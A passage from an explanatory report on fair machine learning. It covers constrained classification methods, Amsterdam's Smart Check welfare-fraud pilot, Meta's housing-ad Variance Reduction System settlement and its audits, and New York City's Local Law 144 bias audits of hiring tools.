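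This solution is optimal on average, but it randomly rejects each qualified member of group A with a probability of 3/13, about 23%, so identical applicants can get different answers. Selecting the top 35 from each group would also produce 30 errors, without randomness. For developers who want one fixed classifier, Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search, which trains a model at each of several fixed penalties for violating the fairness constraint and keeps the one with the best trade-off. The search would fail in this example because any penalty below 1 gives the accurate classifier and any penalty above 1 gives the reversed one.

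### What the theorem guarantees

Let Q̂ be the algorithm's output and Q* the most accurate randomised classifier that satisfies the constraints in the population. For most common types of model, with high probability,

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + O(1/√n),

and the difference between group a's selection rate and the overall rate exceeds its limit by at most

(1 + 2ν)/B + O(1/√n_a).

Here n is the number of training examples, and n_a is the number from group a. O(·) stands for a term that shrinks at the stated rate, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

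The terms with ν and B arise because the game stops early and the multipliers on the fairness constraints are capped. More computation shrinks these terms, but the proof's upper bound on the number of rounds is very loose. For demographic parity with two groups, the bound is 16B² ln 5/ν². Setting B = 100 and ν = 0.01 would bring the terms down to one or two percentage points, but the bound would then be 2.6 billion rounds, each of which trains a model. In practice, the algorithm measures how far the players are from equilibrium and stops once they are close enough.

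The remaining terms are sampling error, which more computing can't remove. With 10,000 training examples from group A and 400 from group B, 1/√n_a is 0.01 for group A and 0.05 for group B, so this part of the guarantee is five times weaker for the smaller group. For equalised odds, the relevant number is smaller still, because it counts only the members of a group who share an outcome. Because the constants are unspecified, an auditor can't use the theorem to calculate a figure for a particular model and would have to measure the gap on fresh data.

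The guarantee covers the population only if the training examples are a random sample of the people the model will be used on. It also requires the learner to find the best available classifier in every round, which heuristic training methods don't ensure. A developer can impose several criteria at once, but the guarantee is vacuous if they contradict each other.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm on four public data sets: 48,842 income records, 7,918 COMPAS defendants, 20,649 law students and 60,420 people from a Dutch census. They trained logistic regressions and decision-tree models on a random three quarters of each data set, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and measured error and disparity on the rest. Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch data, where the models predicted who had a prestigious occupation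 and the groups were men and women.

The algorithm generally matched or beat the alternatives. One alternative, reweighting, gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome become statistically independent. It produced accurate models but often left substantial disparity. All the test examples came from the same files as the training examples, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform under distribution shift.

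### Adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model. According to *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), the method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016 was the first to achieve equalised odds. For each group, it sets one probability of overturning a positive prediction and another of overturning a negative one. A linear program finds the probabilities with the lowest expected loss.

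Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones in group A, but 70% and 20% in group B. If the lender randomly overturns about 16% of group A's approvals and 13% of its refusals, group A's rates also become 70% and 20%. The model now satisfies equalised odds, but only because the lender makes worse decisions about group A, and nobody in group B benefits.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, post-processing reduced disparities to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, though it sometimes made more errors than their own algorithm. Post-processing also requires the decision-maker to know each applicant's group, whereas their algorithm needs this information only during training. The adjustment fully removes the disparity only in the sample used to set it, so some sampling error remains on new applicants.

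Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend post-processing to predictive parity. For each group, they work out every pair of true and false positive rates that the model can reach with some threshold or random mixture of thresholds, and then optimise over these pairs directly. Precision is a ratio, which makes it awkward to constrain. But once the target precision q is fixed, the requirement for a group with base rate p becomes

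p(1 − q) × TPR = (1 − p)q × FPR,

which is linear in the two rates. A search over values of q does the rest. On COMPAS and US income data, the method met approximate versions of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, while changing few decisions and losing little more accuracy than necessary. The impossibility theorems allow this if the tolerances are wide enough. Jiang and Dobriban state the problem for the population, but a developer has to estimate the reachable rates from a sample. They warn that in a small sample, noise can make it look as though no solution exists.

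### Groups within groups

A model can select men and women at the same rate, and black and white people at the same rate, but still select black women and white women at different rates. Suppose the four groups are the same size, and the model selects 60% of white men and black women but 40% of white women and black men. Each sex and each race then has a selection rate of 50%. Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 59,048 groups if each can be specified or left open.

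Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, train models that respect a limit for every such group S at once. One of the measures they use is

P(S) × |P(h = 1) − P(h = 1 | S)| ≤ γ.

The factor P(S), the group's share of the population, stops tiny groups with noisy rates from dominating, but it also weakens their protection. The score of a group that makes up 1% of applicants can never exceed 0.01, so with γ = 0.01 the model could reject all of its members and still satisfy the constraint.

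The solver starts without listing the groups. Whenever it finds a candidate model, a separate search identifies the group with the largest violation. If that violation exceeds the limit γ, the solver adds a constraint for the group and solves the problem again. Often fewer than ten constraints are enough. If the solver finishes, no group in the data exceeds the limit, including groups that nobody thought to check. This guarantee covers only the training sample, because the constraints use probabilities estimated from that sample.

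### Constraints inside a neural network

Developers of neural networks often add a penalty for unfairness to the training error, which discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) instead attaches a final layer that takes the network's scores for a batch of people and returns the closest set of scores that satisfies the fairness constraint. Suppose a batch contains two members of group A with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and two of group B with 0.5 and 0.3. If the constraint requires equal averages, the layer lowers group A's scores and raises group B's by 0.15 each, so both pairs become 0.65 and 0.45. A person's score therefore depends on who else is in the batch.

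This guarantee holds exactly for each batch, but only for average scores, not for decisions. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as scores of 0.5 and 0.5, yet a threshold of 0.6 selects one person from the first pair and nobody from the second. Fairness in each batch also doesn't ensure fairness overall, unless every batch has the same mix of groups. If group A's share varies between 40% and 60% around an average of 50%, and the groups' average scores go up to 0.5, Troxell and colleagues' bound allows the overall gap to exceed the limit by up to 20 points.

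For systems that handle only a few people at a time, the algorithm uses a penalty that rises after batches with too large a gap and falls after others, much like the one in Agarwal and colleagues' game. As the number of batches grows, the average gap, weighted by batch size, approaches the limit or falls below it. The theorem doesn't bound the gap in any one batch or over any fixed number of batches, but it holds even if new applicants don't resemble the training data, because the algorithm corrects the predictions as it makes them.

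### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

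The article came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method. Because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, the city ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. It could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

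Smart Check scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

These are the first model's rates for people with and without Dutch nationality:

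| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This differs from equalised odds, because the false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the base rate. The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, according to the city's labels. Even with equal false positive shares, among applicants with nothing wrong, the model would flag non-Dutch ones about 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones. The false discovery rate, however,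 was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger proportion of their flags were mistaken.

The city tested this model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

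Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm can take an equal false positive share as a constraint, but the city used reweighting. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. Among applications that did not deserve investigation, it did the reverse. In the job example, weights of 0.7 for qualified and 1.3 for unqualified members of group A, and 1.75 and 0.81 for those of group B, would make the weighted share of qualified people 35% in both groups. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts but sets no limit on the trained model's mistakes, so the city had to retrain the model and measure the result.

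The false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. However, the gap in false discovery rates had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by migration background would not protect smaller groups such as migrant women.

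A committee that represented benefit recipients objected to the whole project, writing in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No fairness constraint resolves this objection, because a model can spread needless investigations evenly and still cause too many.

### What the live pilot found

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, the register to April to July.) The bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

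Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low. A model trained mostly on suspicious cases will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants are suspicious, and the city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test, or the reweighting may have overcorrected.

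Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher share for women would then be a difference of 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 points and the margin about 4.1. A pilot of this size can detect a large bias but can't rule out a moderate one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year of testing.

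Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" continuing with a biased model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

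Weeks before the pilot ended, Amsterdam's audit office reported on the city's use of algorithms in general. It asked the city's leaders to discuss with the council how certain they should be that an algorithm is free of bias before using it. The mayor and her colleagues agreed to do so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised clearer rules on who should carry out which bias analysis and when. They also argued that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

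## The fairness limit in Meta's housing-advertising settlement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted a numerical fairness limit in a court settlement with the US government, whereas Amsterdam's officials chose their own fairness measure and could abandon their model when it failed. From January 2023 until June 2026, Meta had to keep the audiences of most housing advertisements close to a set mix of men and women and of racial groups, and report on its compliance every four months.

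### What the government alleged

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in advertisements. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over three practices. Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics. It offered a tool that relied partly on these characteristics to find users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Its own algorithms also relied partly on these characteristics to choose which members of a target audience would see an ad. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first federal challenge to algorithmic bias under the Act.

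Meta could end the first two practices by removing options from a menu, but the third is harder to fix. An advertiser's budget is rarely enough to show the ad to everyone in the target audience, so Meta's software picks the people it predicts are most likely to respond. If it predicts that women will click on a listing for a flat more often than men, it will show the listing mostly to women, even if the landlord asked to reach both.

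Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the court made no finding of liability. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It also withdrew the similar-users tool for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to change who saw them. The settlement did not yet set performance targets for the system. The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, and that agreement extended the settlement, which would otherwise have lapsed, to 27 June 2026.

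### Variance as a distance between distributions

The VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. For each group g, the system calculates two shares:

- The eligible ratio, E_g, is the group's share of all ad impressions, from every advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
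- The delivery ratio, D_g, is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

The variance of the ad is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ Σ_g |E_g − D_g|.

"Variance" has a different meaning here than in ordinary statistics. Suppose the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would make the two distributions match. The formula halves the sum because moving an impression from one group to the other reduces both groups' differences.

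The same holds for the four racial categories that Meta uses: African American, Hispanic, white and other. If their eligible ratios are 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and their delivery ratios are 12%, 18%, 62% and 8%, the differences are 8, 2, 12 and 2 percentage points. Half their sum is 12 points, which equals the excess that white users received. The parties' letter to the court (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, 2023) calls this measure the earth mover's distance, after the least amount of earth that has to be moved to turn one pile into another.

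The baseline counts impressions, so people who see more ads count for more. If a landlord targets 100 men who each saw 200 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 300, the eligible ratios are 40% and 60%, and an ad whose impressions split the same way has zero variance. Zero variance is therefore a kind of demographic parity in which each group gets the same share of this ad as of ads in general, regardless of who is looking for a home.

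A limit on variance also protects small groups less than large ones. Suppose black users make up 10% of the eligible ratio and an ad never reaches any of them. If their share is spread over the other groups, the variance is exactly 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two limits. Race and sex have separate limits, so the system can also miss a skew against black women in particular. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), Ebadolahi, of the advocacy group Upturn, criticises this gap and notes that the system ignores other grounds of discrimination, such as disability and national origin.

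### How the system adjusts bids

Each time Meta has a space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the ads that target that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person seeing the ad will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on it. Meta's software usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget. Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.28. The landlord's ad wins for a woman with a predicted click rate of 3%, because its total value is 0.35, but loses for a man with a predicted rate of 2%, because its total value is only 0.25.

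The VRS multiplies the bid by a further factor. A factor of 1.2 would raise the ad's value for the man to 0.29, enough to win. The system measures an ad's variance at intervals while the ad runs. A machine-learning model trained on past campaigns then adjusts the bid for a given viewer up or down. The model uses the latest variance figures and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the viewer. It doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race.

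This resembles Agarwal and colleagues' training algorithm, which raises a penalty until the groups' rates are close enough. But no comparable theorem bounds the difference that remains under the VRS, so the settlement relies on measuring the results.

### Estimated race

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, but it doesn't store their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines public statistics on how common a surname is in each racial group and where members of each group live. For example, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are black and 60% are white, and black people are three times as likely as white people to live in a certain area. Multiplying gives weights of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so a resident with that surname has an estimated probability of 1.2/1.8, or 67%, of being black. The calculation assumes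 that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability reaches 50%, so this resident would count as black, not two-thirds black. Some of these assignments are wrong, and the errors can hide a disparity. Suppose the method puts 20% of black users in the white group and 20% of white users in the black group. Suppose also that the eligible ratios are 50% each and that an ad's true delivery is 35% black and 65% white, a variance of 15%. The measured black share is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 65% = 41%, so the measured variance is 9% and the ad is within the 10% limit.

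### Differential privacy

Meta adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. The standard is differential privacy, which requires the published result to be almost equally likely whether or not the data include any one person. Formally, a randomised calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person and any set S of results, Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S). A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

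The noise matters most for small ads. Suppose it adds 15 impressions to the men's count and takes 15 from the women's. An evenly delivered ad with 300 impressions then appears to have a variance of 5%, and one with 10,000 impressions a variance of 0.15%. Noise can only increase the measured variance of a perfectly balanced ad.

For other ads, noise can make Meta's compliance look better or worse. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's figures, describes two ways noise could make it look better. If more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, noise moves more of them under the limit than over it. In the period under review, more lay just below. Noise can also push the count below zero for an ad with few impressions. Meta then resets the count to zero, which can lower the measured variance. Guidehouse considered this reset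 normal practice.

### The targets and the verified results

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 10% or at most 5%. It did not require every ad to stay within either limit. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For example, the target percentage of larger ads with a variance by sex of at most 10% rose from 82.6% in April to 87.2% in August and 91.7% in December.

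These are the final targets and the results that Guidehouse verified for May to August 2024:

| Variance | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

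Meta met all eight targets, but 14.5% of the larger ads still had a variance by race above 10%, and the targets did not limit how far above 10% those ads could go. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the targets, Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke spoke of ensuring that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". The targets support only the weaker claim that most housing ads reach an audience close to the baseline.

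### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid for its work, and the Justice Department approved the choice. For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the impression counts by group and its own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage and got the same percentages as Meta. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the counts were right.

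Guidehouse had no data on individual users for the period, so it created a synthetic data set to test how Meta sampled audiences, estimated race and added noise. It found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for assigning race, but accepted the threshold because researchers and regulators commonly use it. Testing on synthetic data can reveal a faulty method, but it can't show whether the 600 impressions that Meta attributed to women went to women.

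Guidehouse also looked at sampling error. Meta estimates the eligible ratios from a sample of users, normally 6,000, but some samples were much smaller. With 385 users, the 95% margin of error on a group's share is about five percentage points, as large as the stricter limit on variance. Guidehouse calculated how much samples of that size or smaller could have inflated coverage, and found the effect smaller than the margin by which Meta had met each target. The calculation left out some impressions, for instance because the user's sex or area was unknown, but too few to change the result.

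The settlement allowed the reviewer to request any further information it needed to verify the targets, and if Meta refused, a court could ultimately decide the matter. But none of the targets concerned the price of ads or the number of people who saw them, so outside researchers had to measure those themselves.

### An audit with paired ads

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the VRS on live ads. The researchers bought ads as any customer could, without special access. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. None of the six ads was for housing, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads. They promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. The researchers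 expected several of these ads to reach a skewed audience with the VRS off.

The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports the media market where they live. To infer race from location, the researchers chose black voters from some markets and white voters from others. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Six ads, two characteristics and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

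The system met the settlement's requirements. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs without the system, but fell below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them as the average delivery ratios of the ads with the system on. This assumes that the system works on average. The assumption is less worrying because, in a separate check, about 43% of the voters whom Meta matched to accounts were black, close to the 42% that the researchers had used as the baseline.

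With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These figures largely reflect the same effect, since the versions with and without the system had the same budget. The two versions ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference between the versions in a pair. The tests also used very small campaigns, so they can't show what the system costs a large advertiser.

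Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets, but the system had much less effect on them. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% black without the VRS, 43–44% black with a housing label, and 55–60% black with an employment or credit label. With the latter two labels, variance stayed above 10%.

### People, impressions and levelling down

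Imana and colleagues object to the metric as well as to Meta's way of meeting it. The metric counts impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero, although it reached 100 men and only one woman. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people in each group who see the ad.

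The metric also permits levelling down, which makes groups equal by reducing what the better-off group gets without giving the other group more. In the auction example, Meta could multiply the landlord's bid for the woman by 0.7. The ad's value would fall from 0.35 to 0.26, so she would no longer see it, and neither would the man. Across many auctions, changes like this bring the delivery ratios closer together without anyone seeing more housing ads. In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared had fewer viewers with the system on. A rule against reducing total impressions would limit this, but the settlement doesn't have one.

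Their remaining objection is that coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet the targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest alone. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the limit. If these were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with 19% if they were chosen at random. The researchers don't allege that Meta did this, and impressions may be less concentrated among housing ads than among political ones. Guidehouse had the impression counts for each housing ad and could have checked.

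The researchers tested a different design in a further 36 comparisons. They divided the $20 budget equally among black men, black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate $5 campaign for each group. In the great majority of comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group than a single campaign with the VRS, and so cost less per person. A fairness limit on ad delivery therefore doesn't have to raise costs as much as Meta's system did. However, equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach.

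Housing advertisers couldn't use this method on Meta, because the settlement bars them from targeting people by race or sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets itself, using the race estimates it already makes for the VRS. This might work less well than it did in the experiment, which used the race recorded in voter files. It would also make the system's use of race more explicit.

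Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have replied publicly to the audit. Meta's stated aim was modest from the start. Writing for the company, Cormican (2022) said in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that the method would make the audience that sees a housing ad "more closely" reflect the eligible audience. The audit supports that description but gives little support to the broader hope that the system would help more people find a home.

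### The end of court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, lists no filings after January 2023, so as of that update neither side had asked the court to extend the term or end it early. No later extension seems to have been announced, so the term probably ended as planned. If it did, the court can no longer enforce the targets, and Meta no longer has to report on them. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations during the term would also have ended, although the government permanently gave up its claims over what Meta did before the settlement.

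The public record of compliance runs only to August 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, which together cover just under half of the time for which the targets applied.

Meta still had special rules for housing, employment and financial ads a month after the expiry date, according to its *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026). Those rules concern the audience settings that advertisers choose. It is unclear whether the VRS still adjusts bids, or what variance limit it is now meant to meet.

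## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. Unlike Meta's settlement, it sets no numerical targets for fairness. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country.

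### Tools, auditors and notices

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the rule, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview can therefore fall outside the law.

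The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each category. It must notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

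### Two kinds of impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the impact ratio divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate of any category:

impact ratio of g = (selection rate of g) / (selection rate of the most selected category).

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. If every ratio were 1, the tool would satisfy demographic parity, but the calculation doesn't take into account which candidates were qualified.

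For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. Each category's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any category.

The median may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median. The employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and four are women. The published impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio of the interview rates is 0.25.

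### The four-fifths rule

Many readers of these audits compare the ratios with 0.8, a benchmark from federal employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, also covers practices that look neutral but fall more harshly on one group, which lawyers call disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

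The four-fifths rule isn't the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a court case. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

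Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio, such as 0.8. In DCWP's other example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though the figure might help someone bring a claim under Title VII.

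### Why the ratio needs a sample size

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool selects 30 men and 23 women. The impact ratio is 0.77, below four-fifths. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance when the true rates are equal:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, 53/200 or 26.5%. The standard error is 6.2 percentage points, so z = 7/6.2, or about 1.1. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the true rates were equal, that would happen 5% of the time, and a gap of seven points or more in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time.

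Now suppose each group has 10,000 applicants and the rates are 30% and 25%. The ratio is 0.83, which is above four-fifths, but the standard error of the difference is only 0.63 percentage points, so z is about 7.9. If the true rates were equal, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be below one in a hundred trillion.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio | z |
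|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% and 23% | 0.77 | 0.48 to 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 30% and 25% | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.87 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 30% and 29.8% | 0.993 | 0.989 to 0.998 | 3.1 |

The four-fifths rule flags only the tool with 100 applicants per group, where the evidence is weakest. A significance test flags the other two, including one whose gap is too small to matter much. The confidence interval is more useful than either because it shows how large the disparity may be and how uncertain the estimate is. Local Law 144 requires neither a test nor an interval. The city's implementing rule allows substitute data when an employer has too little data of its own for a "statistically significant bias audit", but it doesn't define the phrase.

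The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio for acceptances is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

Small categories are a further problem because the highest rate may be due to chance. The "culture fit" example has 168 applicants, of whom four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up just over 2% of applicants, and an auditor may leave out the ratio only for categories below 2%. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If each man had an even chance of scoring above the median, at least three of the four would do so 31% of the time. In those cases, any category with a scoring rate of 50% would have an impact ratio of 0.67 or less.

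### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits because the city kept no public collection. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. Just over half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which categories could serve as the comparison. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most of the people assessed, and the researchers found no audit in which it had failed a tool.

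Missing data affected 83% of the audits. To measure how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are of unknown race or sex, the group's selection rate must lie between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

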